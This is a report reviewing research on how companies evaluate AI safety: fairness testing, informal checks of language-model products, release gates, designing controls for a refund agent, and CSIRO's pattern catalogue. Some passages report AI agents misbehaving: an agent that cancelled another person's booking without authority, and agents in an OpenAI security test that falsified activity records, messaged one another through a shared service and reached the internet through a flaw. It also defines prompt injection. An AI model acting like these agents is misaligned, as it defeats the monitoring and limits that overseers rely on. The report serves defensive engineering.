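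The review counts how many papers mention each obstacle, so a count of 120, about three-quarters of the papers, does not mean that three-quarters of companies face the problem. Researchers often set out to ask about obstacles, and people who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

### How fairness testing became more routine

Fairness testing checks whether a system produces systematically worse results for some groups than for others. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never done it, and those who had were usually acting on their own initiative or responding to a public incident. Some developers discovered biases "by happenstance", and some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias.

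Studies published after 2023 describe more established procedures. Fairness specialists at several companies had built dedicated testing pipelines. Voria and colleagues, whose study is in the review, found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools. Some teams had begun to look for bias in their training data while still defining the problem, and user researchers were contributing examples of harm.

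New tools and dedicated jobs probably both helped make evaluation more routine. Before 2022, practitioners knew little about open-source fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Later studies found teams using them to audit products, so developers didn't have to write every measurement from scratch. Companies also created jobs such as responsible AI engineer, so the work depended less on volunteers.

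Part of the apparent change may come from whom the researchers interviewed. Some of the later studies recruited fairness specialists, who are more likely than ordinary developers to have a testing pipeline. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that companies took AI ethics more seriously by 2023, but that perception is weak evidence of how much testing companies did. Even in finance, healthcare and recruitment, where discrimination law applies, organisations often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

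### How teams test language-model products

Most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, such as a model that scores loan applications. Newer research on products built with language models suggests that many teams have had to start again with informal methods.

The earliest of these studies, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), provides a baseline from one very large company, Microsoft. The researchers interviewed 26 people there, then emailed a survey to 12,878 and received 332 responses, 182 of them about language-model features. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of employers, from organisations with fewer than five people to those with more than 500. It draws on interviews between February and May 2025 with 19 practitioners, who mostly built products on other companies' models.

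*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 case studies with a survey of practitioners. It focuses on 86 survey respondents whose AI agents were in live or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 said how they evaluated their agents.

| Study | Source of the figure | Manual or informal checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Microsoft survey, 182 responses on language models | 76.6% reported manual effort; 46.5% reported ad hoc choice of metrics |
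| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviews | 12 people (63%) began with informal "vibe checks" |
| Pan and colleagues | 31 survey respondents | 74% had people check the agent's outputs |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 case studies | 75% had no benchmark set |

These percentages measure different things, so they should not be averaged. Van der Maden and colleagues also misquote two of the Microsoft figures. They say teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but this is the share of respondents who reported any manual effort. They also say only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, but this is the share who reported that such mechanisms were missing or inconsistent.

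A vibe check means trying the product and judging the answers by feel. Some are fairly orderly. For example, the designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different fictional characters, read the answers aloud, and scored each out of ten in a spreadsheet. Van der Maden and colleagues defend such checks as a necessary first step because they pick up qualities that standard metrics miss. Their argument is persuasive for tone or usefulness, but much less so for rare and serious harms. Even if someone picked 20 prompts at random and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the bank's 300 prompts.

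Most of the 19 interviewees wanted more systematic methods. Thirteen used automated tests, and eleven were trying to make their methods reusable, though most had not got as far as they wanted. Only six described documenting their methods for others. At Microsoft in 2024, about 49% of respondents had adopted team standards for evaluation, and 30% had scheduled automated tests.

Pan and colleagues report that 74% of agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but their data doesn't show that it was the primary method. Respondents could select several methods, and 52% also used a language model to judge outputs. With 31 answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Human evaluation here also includes experts approving an agent's suggestions in live use. This can protect users very well, but it doesn't give a team a test to rerun before switching to a new model. The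 finding that 75% of teams had no benchmark set, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with expected results, is better evidence that teams lack a release test. Those 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions with live users.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, asked specifically about safety in interviews with 18 developers who build software on existing models and in a survey of another 86. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing the model's safety, but some were much more careful than others. One participant's team picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe, while others combined automatic scoring with human review of doubtful cases.

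Few of the 18 began by examining the model or datasets they were building on. Five described studying safety information about the model, three had looked at the contents of the datasets, and three had worked out what would be sensitive for their particular users. Eight relied on other companies to follow good safety practice, much as executives in the Stanford and Accenture survey expected model developers to carry the main burden.

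Gao and colleagues also classified 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance on a system, featured in 31% of them, yet survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns. The researchers take this as a sign that developers give it too little attention. The evidence is thin, because the concern still scored 4.21 out of 5, against 4.56 for the highest-rated one, and the incidents involved other people's systems, including self-driving cars.

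All of the evidence so far comes from people's accounts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the public code of 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Tests found in the code | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
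| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or file so that an agent reading it obeys the attacker. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which such outside material could influence a later command, file operation or disclosure of data. Only eight projects in the study had adversarial tests, so at least 37 of these 45 had none. Safeguards were far more common than adversarial tests. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation control.

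The code can show that a test exists but not whether anyone runs it or acts on the result. Companies may also keep their adversarial tests private, so 5.1% is probably too low an estimate for commercial products. But these are popular projects, and nearly nine in ten had conventional tests, so software teams clearly know how to make testing routine.

### Testing competes with shipping

More than 120 of the papers in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies prioritise other development work over responsible AI. The complaint appears in papers from 2019 to 2025, even as awareness grew and fairness testing became more established.

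Responsible AI staff usually have to work within a timetable and budget set by the product team. In a 2024 study by Lancaster and colleagues, practitioners said that lack of time had limited them to surface-level checks for bias. A short deadline would also weaken the evidence at the bank's release gate. A reviewer who needs two minutes per answer can read 480 answers in two working days. If none is harmful, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%, or 600 harmful conversations a day at the bank's volume. The same reviewer would need more than twelve working days to read the 3,000 answers required for a bound of 0.1%.

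Teams can also launch on schedule despite the problems a test has found. A data scientist at a large company told van der Maden and colleagues that when findings arrive late and without a solution, the response is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The company then has a known fault that nobody will pay to fix. Ten of the 19 interviewees said they had to lobby to get resources or attention for evaluation. One designer of voice systems for vehicles explained that an early project has to win internal funding, so user studies matter only if they help its case.

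Among the practitioners with deployed agents, 38% told Pan and colleagues that their top priority was technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% put compliance first and 3% put governance first. These answers suggest that teams will support a safety test more readily if it also catches ordinary faults. They don't show indifference to harm, since reliability overlaps with safety.

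Product teams are often unsure who can delay a launch. Engineers and ethics specialists tend to see the product manager, who sets a product's priorities, as the person to convince. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management. They found that the managers instead saw their job as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, and that uncertainty about who was responsible held them back. If the leaders have set no standard for safety evidence, the engineer waits for the product manager, who waits for the leaders.

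Product managers took low-effort steps without organisational incentives, such as reviewing outputs with their team or protecting personal data. Audits, red teaming and launch delays needed support from leadership. Smith and colleagues report that leadership commitment and company principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. They used logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than probabilities, so the figure probably overstates the difference in percentages. If 30% of managers without such support followed a practice, multiplying the odds by 14 would raise the share to 86%, slightly less than three times as many. That would still be a large difference, but companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways, such as having more money.

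Commercial priorities also affect whom a team consults. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared 56 guidance documents with answers from 130 practitioners, ten of whom they also interviewed. The guidance recommends involving outsiders partly to anticipate risks and to give affected communities more say, but companies mainly involved people for commercial reasons, such as increasing the product's value to customers or complying with the law. A team working that way can easily miss harms to people who neither buy nor use the product.

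Making safety evaluation routine is harder for small companies. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in start-ups and small businesses recognised the need to assess their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees, at a small company, attributed the difficulty to not having a big budget.

### Too few people know how to test

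More than 120 of the papers also mention a lack of expertise. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness that responsible AI matters from the knowledge needed to act on it. Awareness has grown much faster than this knowledge.

A team without that knowledge may run a test and draw the wrong conclusion. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the metrics they had picked to justify the model. In a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This often fails because other details, such as occupation, can reveal the same information. It may also leave the team unable to measure the disparity.

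Experienced software engineers also have to unlearn the expectation that a finished program will pass all its unit tests, which are small checks with definite right answers. One Microsoft interviewee had to explain to engineers that 63 failures on a benchmark could be acceptable, because the benchmark was meant to show the system's limits. An engineer who insists on a perfect score may create a gate that no version can pass. Many product teams lack the judgement to decide how many failures to allow, and of what kind. About a third of the Microsoft respondents had involved data scientists in writing tests, and an engineer on a team without one said they couldn't work out what was going wrong.

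In Gao and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents agreed that a lack of people made AI safety harder to handle. Executives in the Stanford and Accenture survey were far less worried about a shortage of skills. The questions and samples differ, but executives may also not notice the shortage if engineers improvise a test and the product ships on time.

### Policies that engineers can't apply

Deng and colleagues found in more than 100 papers the complaint that guidance is too abstract for daily work. Bughin surveyed over 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe in 2024 and found that companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. For example, the principle "be fair" applies to choosing data, training a model and reviewing its answers, but an engineer has to do something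 different at each stage.

Even a rule that sounds specific can leave the decision to the engineer. One developer told Gao and colleagues about a ban on untrusted third-party libraries (ready-made code from outside the company) that did not properly define "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. 79% of survey respondents agreed that interpreting safety policy was a problem. Practice varies widely where companies leave the details open. One interviewee's company required encryption before anyone transferred a dataset, while another interviewee's team had only agreed verbally to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office.

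Academic frameworks have not met every team's needs. A researcher working on media filtering complained to van der Maden and colleagues that "none of them have been tested in product", so her team built its own.

Safety evaluation requires translating policies into tests, but compliance staff, product managers and engineers have little training in this. Across the studies in Deng and colleagues' review, compliance staff and product managers felt unprepared to turn governance goals into steps that engineers could carry out. Engineers often could not explain the results of a fairness audit to designers, managers or lawyers.

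A governance specialist at a large software company described to van der Maden and colleagues how disagreement over what to evaluate can distort a test. She called a meeting to agree on what the company was evaluating and found that the product managers and designers meant the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something quite different. They settled on "groundedness", which measures whether the customer's own documents support an answer. She said it was the option the others rejected least. Groundedness is useful, but a bank's assistant could score perfectly on it while quoting loan terms from an out-of-date brochure. The team would have a repeatable test, but for a risk it chose because everyone could accept the name.

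### Scores that don't lead to a repair

Most responsible AI tools evaluate a model's outputs. In many papers, Deng and colleagues found calls for help with earlier stages of development, such as defining the problem, choosing data and managing the people who label it. A team that checks only the outputs may detect a problem without finding its source.

Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of their 19 interviewees described it. A poor answer from the bank's assistant might come from the model, the instructions, the document search or a combination. The data scientist who saw faults go live said finding the cause could require a separate set of tests. Another interviewee sometimes found it easier to start again.

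But part of the problem is organisational. The governance specialist asked her colleagues what they would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody replied when she asked whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product. Better diagnostic tools would help the engineers find the fault, but someone with the authority to withdraw the product would still have to decide whether it should stay on sale in the meantime, preferably before the score is known.

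If safety test results rarely change the product, a manager has little reason to pay for more testing, and the team never gets the practice that would make its results more useful. The interviews fit that explanation, although none of the researchers followed a team long enough to observe this.

### Would more knowledge be enough?

In the review, missing expertise and low priority come up about equally often, in more than 120 papers each, so we can't tell from the counts which matters more. Training is the easier remedy for a company to accept because it doesn't require anyone to delay a product.

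Awareness of a problem is not enough to change practice. Kallina and colleagues cite earlier research in which awareness of responsible AI principles alone did not influence what practitioners did. In Deng and colleagues' review, practitioners became more aware between 2019 and 2025 but still reported that responsible AI was a low priority. Neither finding rules out a benefit from practical skill, which has grown much less than awareness.

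The evaluators of the product that went live with known faults had tested it and found the problem, so more training in testing would not have changed what the company knew. But they had arrived late and without a solution. A more skilled team might have traced the cause and offered a two-day repair, a delay that a manager could more easily have accepted. Expertise can therefore make it easier for managers to prioritise safety, though it can't ensure that they do.

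More money and attention would not be enough to make evaluation routine. Microsoft had data scientists, internal tools and ample money in 2024, yet almost half the respondents reported that teams chose metrics ad hoc. Some qualities are also hard for any team to measure. Van der Maden and colleagues report that Google's NotebookLM team found it could not determine from ordinary rating scales whether an AI-generated podcast was entertaining.

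Priorities probably constrain release gates more than a lack of training does. The product managers in Smith and colleagues' study could review outputs on their own initiative, but they needed support from above for a gate that could stop a launch. Training would improve the test used at the gate, but it would not give the test team the authority to block a launch.

That conclusion rests mainly on the beliefs of practitioners, who are not neutral. People responsible for evaluation have a reason to blame their budgets, while the managers who set those budgets might point to tests that produced nothing useful. A proper comparison would give some teams training, others protected time for testing, and a third group both, then examine what each group tested before its next few releases. Only two of 161 studies were controlled experiments, far too few to settle the matter. Deng and colleagues call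 for researchers to spend longer inside companies, but say that access to practitioners remains a significant constraint.

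## Is safety added too late, and does the timing matter?

A release gate tests a product that is nearly finished. If the test reveals a fault in the product's basic structure, the team has to rebuild part of it, delay the launch or release the product with the fault. Many researchers therefore argue that companies treat safety as a check near release when it should shape the system's structure from the start. Even if most companies do leave safety until late, they may lose little where late changes are easy to make.

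Reviews of research on AI agents often state as a principle that safety should be designed in early. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) says designers must develop safety together with the architecture, not add it afterwards. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) likewise says engineers should build in trust from the outset instead of retrofitting it after a failure.

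In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) offer incidents as evidence. One involved an Australian who asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The booking service did not check whether the agent had authority to cancel other people's reservations, so the agent removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation. A better model might not have tried the cancellation, but a permission check in the booking service would have prevented it whichever model the agent used.

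The full title of Lu and Bengio's article ends "Not Optional, Not Later", but they do not compare projects that dealt with safety early with those that dealt with it late. They mainly describe an architecture in which software around the model checks each important action before carrying it out, and can block the action or refer it to a person. They say the system inside these controls may be a complete agent with its own guardrails, so their design is compatible with adding some protection to a finished product.

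### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop builds an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues 500 refunds a day, averaging £80. To launch quickly, the engineers give the agent a single payment-service key that can refund any order for any amount. They instruct it in writing to refund only the customer's own orders, up to £200.

With per-action permissions, the payment service would check every refund separately. It would need to know which customer is in the conversation, whether that customer placed the order and how much they paid. Engineers who plan for this before launch can have the login system issue a temporary credential for each conversation, which every other service then passes on. To add it after launch, they would have to change the login system, the chat, the order database, the payment service and each of the agent's tools, and retest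 them all while customers were using them. A £200 refund limit is much easier to add because it takes one rule in the payment service. It would stop a £900 refund but not a £90 refund on somebody else's order.

A complete log connects each refund to the conversation, the versions of the model and instructions, and the order data the agent used. The engineers can start logging after launch, though they would have to add a common reference number to several services and couldn't recover records that nobody kept. If the shop discovers after 60 days that some refunds were wrong, it has 30,000 to check, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. The payment service should record each payment, because an agent may falsify its own records. Lu and Bengio report that in a security test at OpenAI, agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another.

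The shop could make payments reversible by holding each refund for 24 hours before sending the money. The payment system then needs a "pending" state, the accounts have to handle cancelled refunds, and customers have to expect a day's delay. Adding the hold later means changing all of these, and it won't bring back money the shop has already sent. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the shop loses £400 a day, or £24,000 over 60 days. The hold prevents those losses only if somebody checks the pending refunds and finds the errors within the day.

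An output filter scans the agent's messages before the customer sees them. Because it sits between the model and the chat window, engineers can add or replace it at any time without changing the other services. It may catch an insult or another customer's address. But when it scans the message "Your £900 refund is on its way", the agent may already have issued the refund.

*Parallax* (2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that filters, prompts and safety training improve a model's judgements but do not constrain its actions. It compares them to a security policy that users are supposed to follow but the operating system does not enforce. Structural limits can confine the agent to the customer's own orders, but they can't detect whether the customer is lying about a broken kettle, so the shop still needs a model with good judgement.

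How hard it is to make changes late also depends on how the engineers first connected the agent to other services. If all its requests pass through one gateway, they can later add a ceiling, a log or human approval there. If each tool contacts the payment service in its own way, they have to find and change every connection. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a similar division, in which the model proposes actions and the surrounding architecture validates, limits and records them. A shop that does not yet know which controls it will need could build the gateway first and choose many of the controls later.

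### Looking for structural faults before building

Aerospace and nuclear engineers have long used formal methods to find safety requirements during design. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, analysts list the ways each part of a system could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. A failure that scores 6, 4 and 8 gets 192 points and takes priority over one that scores 9, 2 and 3, which gets 54.

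This approach can miss accidents in which every part works as intended. In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, arising from interactions among people, technology and their surroundings. She and John Thomas later turned this idea into a method called system theoretic process analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the method's four steps, which the shop could apply to its refund agent.

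1. List the losses that matter, such as money or customers' trust, and the hazards that could cause them. One hazard is that the shop pays the same refund twice.
2. Draw the control structure. The agent sends a refund command to the payment service, which sends back a confirmation.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it or to give it at the wrong time. Repeating a refund command after the payment has gone through is unsafe.
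4. Work out how that could happen. The payment service might pay the customer but its confirmation might get lost, so the agent tries again.

In this scenario neither part has failed. The agent has a sensible retry rule, and the payment service pays each valid request. A test of the agent's answers would probably miss the problem, because every message to the customer would look correct. The analysis leads to a design requirement that each refund carry a unique number, so the payment service can reject repeats.

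Rismani and her co-authors tried STPA on three kinds of AI system: a statistical model to warn of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm for insulin doses, and image generators for storyboards. The steps worked but needed adapting for models with opaque workings or uncertain capabilities. The two medical systems were still in development, so the analysis came early enough to influence their design. The study covered how to apply the method and what analysts gain from it, but did not measure whether the resulting products were safer.

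### When safety work begins

Most evidence about timing in AI projects comes from interviews, which are better for identifying neglected stages than for establishing when safety work began. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 people at six companies who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Specialists outside the product teams often identified the risks, and one interviewee said some recommended fixes could take months or years. A research scientist said the team might have collected better data if it had known about the risks beforehand.

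Many of the 30 participants thought that FMEA and STPA would be useful "earlier in development". This is weak evidence that the methods would work, because the participants had heard only a five-minute introduction to each and just two were engineers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported that it was still unclear whether anyone had used either method on AI in practice. Academic applications often start late too. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that most studies of systems containing machine learning analysed only how the systems operated after deployment. Such an analysis can easily miss a fault that began in the training data.

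Fairness problems can begin well before the test that detects them. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Fairness problems often began with unrepresentative data, poor labelling or gaps in coverage. A test before launch may detect the resulting bias, but the team then has to go back to the data to correct it.

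Choosing a model is one of a deployer's earliest decisions and can be one of the hardest to reverse. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, a version of their study of downstream developers, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) judged that practices in preparation and model selection were often inadequate. This is reasonable evidence that many teams neglect early safety work, but it does not measure the effects of the delay.

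### Do late fixes really cost more?

The usual evidence that late fixes are expensive is a chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. It used data from large projects of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For the larger projects, the cost of fixing a fault rose about 100-fold between the requirements stage and delivery. The increase was much smaller for small projects.

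*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation of this effect to Boehm's book or related works. The original studies did not publish their data points, and two left it unclear whether "cost" meant effort or money. Later authors sometimes made the evidence look broader than it was. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sets of figures as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's came from real projects, and four were fictitious examples.

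Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time, the stage at which each fault entered the project and the stage at which they removed it. The table gives the minutes of work per fault. The "slow" columns show the 90th percentile, the time the slowest tenth of repairs exceeded.

| Stage where the fault began | Median, fixed in first review | Median, fixed in system test | Slow, fixed in first review | Slow, fixed in system test |
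|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | 42 | 126 |
| Design | 11 | 13 | 37 | 40 |
| Code | 10 | 13 | 35 | 47 |

The only statistically significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in tests of individual program units. Faults in requirements took nearly twice as long to fix in system testing, but the times varied so much that chance could explain the difference. The results are consistent with a moderate effect, but hardly with a 100-fold one in projects like these.

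The projects were typically small, with about six people working for two months. All used a development process, promoted by the employer of two of the authors, that emphasises early planning and review. The data stopped before delivery. About a quarter of the faults were in documentation. A 13-minute repair is more like correcting a sentence in the refund agent's instructions than adding permission checks across five services. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still hold for a system's baseline architecture, where bad early decisions may be too expensive to change.

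Even there, the increase need not be enormous. In a study they cite of a million-line missile defence system, design changes took about twice as much effort as changes to implementation and tests. Boehm attributed this result to a process that removed architectural risks early. By contrast, participants from IBM and Toshiba at a series of workshops reported that faults in large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix after delivery, but they gave no raw data.

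None of these figures is about AI, where the costs could be higher or lower. Rewriting an agent's instructions takes minutes, but filling a gap in the training data may mean collecting more data and retraining the model, which a deployer usually can't do with another company's model.

The multiplier matters because some early protection will turn out to be unnecessary. Let E be the cost of building a protection at the start and k the number of times more it costs after launch. Let p be the chance that the system will need it, and H the cost of the harm before the company adds it. Building early is cheaper on average if

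E < p(kE + H).

If there is no harm to consider, this simplifies to p > 1/k. With Boehm's multiplier of 100, a chance above 1% of needing the protection would justify building it early. With a multiplier of 2, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and many companies could sensibly wait.

If the harm before the repair costs five times as much as building the protection, the chance required to justify building it early falls from 50% to about 14% at a multiplier of 2. Even if late work costs no more than early work, the required chance is only 17%. The case for building reversible payments early therefore depends mostly on how much money the shop could lose before it noticed a fault, and not on Boehm's chart. A company can estimate that loss for its own product.

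### What developers can't know at the start

Some safety work has to come late, because developers don't fully know what a model can do until they have trained it. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) relate this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, when they have less power to change it. They recommend testing at several stages, because tests during training can do more to shape the model, while later tests measure actual harm more accurately. Some tests are also more trustworthy when they are run late and separately from development. Before a release decision, DeepMind uses prompts that the development team has not seen, much as the bank needed new prompts after correcting its assistant.

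Requirements also change. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) draws on 16 interviews about AI systems that interpret sensor data, in which practitioners said that requirements kept shifting with model updates, new sensors and regulation. The people Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed in 2022 also questioned how FMEA or STPA could work for a model with no defined use or with many uses. This objection is serious for a frontier developer, but less so for the shop, which knows that its agent will issue refunds. A rule that the agent can refund only the customer's own orders is useful however capable the model is.

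It is harder to decide in advance when an agent should stop and ask a person. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose a score for this, with limits that engineers set before deployment. The score rises with the number of times the agent has prompted the user (n) and with the user's resistance (S), which combines slow replies, refusals and abandoned tasks. It also rises as the user's trust (T) falls from its starting value of 1:

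score = 0.1 × e^(0.15n) × S / T, up to a maximum of 1.

The agent must switch to more cautious actions at a score of 0.6 and hand over to a person at a higher limit. In one example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected five, which contributes to an S of 1.58. After five prompts, trust has fallen to 0.6 and the score is 0.56, just under the limit for switching to more cautious actions.

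This score would miss one of the refund agent's worst errors, which is sending a refund to the wrong customer. That customer replies promptly and refuses nothing, so S is 0.5. After one prompt, with trust still at 1, the score is only 0.06. The engineers would have set a limit early, but on a measure of the customer's annoyance rather than the shop's loss.

Almohammadi and colleagues also applied their check to recorded runs of seven language models on 208 test scenarios. It meaningfully increased refusals of harmful tasks only for the two models that already refused more than 80% of them, raising one model's rate from 84.1% to 90.9%. A late check is evidently a poor substitute for a model that already refuses harmful tasks. The experiment can't show whether designing the check in from the start would have worked better, because all the recorded runs came from agents without it.

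Structural limits also need late testing, since a capable agent may find a way through them. In OpenAI's 2026 security test, the agents were supposed to work independently but shared a service for installing software. Lu and Bengio report that the agents used it to leave one another notes, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Giving each session its own installation service would have removed that channel, even if nobody had foreseen that agents would use it to communicate. But the agents also reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service. The designers could not have listed that flaw in advance, so they also needed monitoring that would lead someone to intervene. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication in May, but the tests continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July.

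The shop can handle some of this uncertainty by limiting the agent's authority at first. If the agent only recommends refunds and an employee approves each one, the shop needs the gateway and the logs but can postpone the 24-hour hold. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds models in agents, supports fitting the structure to the use because a lightweight personal tool and a company-wide platform need different design choices. It also found that more capable agents do not necessarily have more mature safety controls. The shop would therefore have to require per-refund permissions and reversible payments before letting the agent pay customers without approval.

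## Which patterns already exist, and have they been tested?

An engineer looking for a ready-made design for these controls, or for the bank's release gate, would probably start with the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, which a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compiled and publishes free online. Few of its dozens of patterns concern testing, and there is hardly any record of a company using those few on a product.

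### How CSIRO built the catalogue

Lu and colleagues looked for patterns in other people's published work. They searched academic databases for papers offering solutions for responsible AI, and read the first ten pages of Google results for material from companies and governments. They excluded anything that only discussed principles or only concerned algorithms, which left 205 academic items and 69 from elsewhere.

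The team then generalised from solutions that recurred. Several papers, for example, used federated learning to protect privacy by training a model across many devices without gathering their data in one place, so "federated learner" became a pattern. The team took known uses from the same material and from an additional manual search. *Design Patterns* mostly named designs that developers were already using, whereas a CSIRO pattern could begin with a handful of research papers. The literature search ended in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, although CSIRO has since updated some entries and published a separate catalogue for AI agents.

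Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, counted 63 patterns in three groups.

| Group | Patterns | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | Rules and oversight by regulators, managers and teams | Ethics committee, risk assessment, certification |
| Process | 17 | Steps in developing and running a system | Acceptance testing, phased deployment |
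| Product | 22 | Features of the system itself | A switch that turns the AI off, a "black box" recorder |

Only two of the 63 patterns belong to the testing stage. Two others are directly relevant to safety evaluation, one for writing testable requirements and one for checking a system in live use.

### What the evaluation patterns contain

CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement* pattern (RAI means responsible AI) gives every requirement specific acceptance criteria, because principles are too abstract to check. At the bank, "the assistant must not mislead customers" might become "the assistant quotes the interest rate in the current product document". CSIRO lists lower ethical risk as a benefit. The drawbacks are extra work and a poor fit with intangible qualities such as human-centred values. If nobody can tell whether a system meets a requirement, CSIRO advises the team to revise or remove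 it. Revising it is sensible, but removing it is risky because the system can still cause the harm that the requirement was meant to prevent.

CSIRO's *RAI Acceptance Testing* covers the next step, which is making sure the system meets the requirements a team has drawn from its principles. The team attaches tests to each requirement, and these act as a contract between the customer and the developers. The team also keeps a history of the tests, including who fixed each fault and how, and may appoint a testing leader for each principle. CSIRO warns that the tests may need frequent updates and can't cover every concern.

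The bank's engineers would still have most of the design work to do. CSIRO does not say how many prompts to run, how many failures to allow, or who may waive a failed test. Other entries supply some of the other parts of a release gate. The pattern for continuous deployment keeps the old version running beside the new one, so operators can quickly move customers back. Another pattern records which versions of the data, model and code belong together. The engineers could build much of the gate from these patterns, but would have to work out the statistics and the waiver rule themselves.

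CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator* pattern uses software to compare a system's outputs with its requirements after launch. The software runs as often as the team chooses and sends an alert when a preset condition is met. The online shop could use it every hour to compare each refund with the original order. CSIRO notes that the method works badly for risks that are hard to quantify.

### Who has used them?

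The remaining testing pattern, CSIRO's *RAI Assessment for Test Cases*, recommends checking the tests themselves for problems such as private information in the test data. All four entries have a "known uses" section, but most of the examples come from research.

| Pattern | Known uses that CSIRO lists |
|---|---|
| Verifiable requirement | Three statements from two of the catalogue team's own papers |
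| Acceptance testing | Three research methods, one for robots and two for detecting unfairness |
| Assessment for test cases | Two research methods and a software tool, all for generating tests |
| Continuous validator | Three commercial monitoring products and a description of OpenAI's practices |

As CSIRO describes them, the examples for the test-case pattern generate tests, but none checks whether a test raises an ethical problem, so they don't really use the pattern. The monitoring products are the best evidence in the table because Amazon and Microsoft sell two of them to companies with live systems. Even for these products, CSIRO gives no results from a customer.

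Governance patterns have stronger examples. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment* lists a Canadian government tool for assessing automated decisions and a framework that New South Wales agencies must use when they develop AI. In the 2023 catalogue paper, Lu and colleagues name an organisation, scheme or product for all 24 governance patterns and 13 of the 14 product patterns, but for only about a third of the process patterns and neither of the two testing patterns. Some of the governance examples are weak too, such as Google's annual diversity report for the "diverse team" pattern.

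The main evidence that companies have adopted the catalogue comes from an article by CSIRO researchers, *Operationalizing Responsible AI at Scale*. It reports that industry partners have put some of the patterns into their governance policies and development guidelines. It doesn't name the partners or the patterns, but it gives chatbot development as an example and cites the paper on financial chatbots. One of that paper's authors worked at the Australian bank Westpac.

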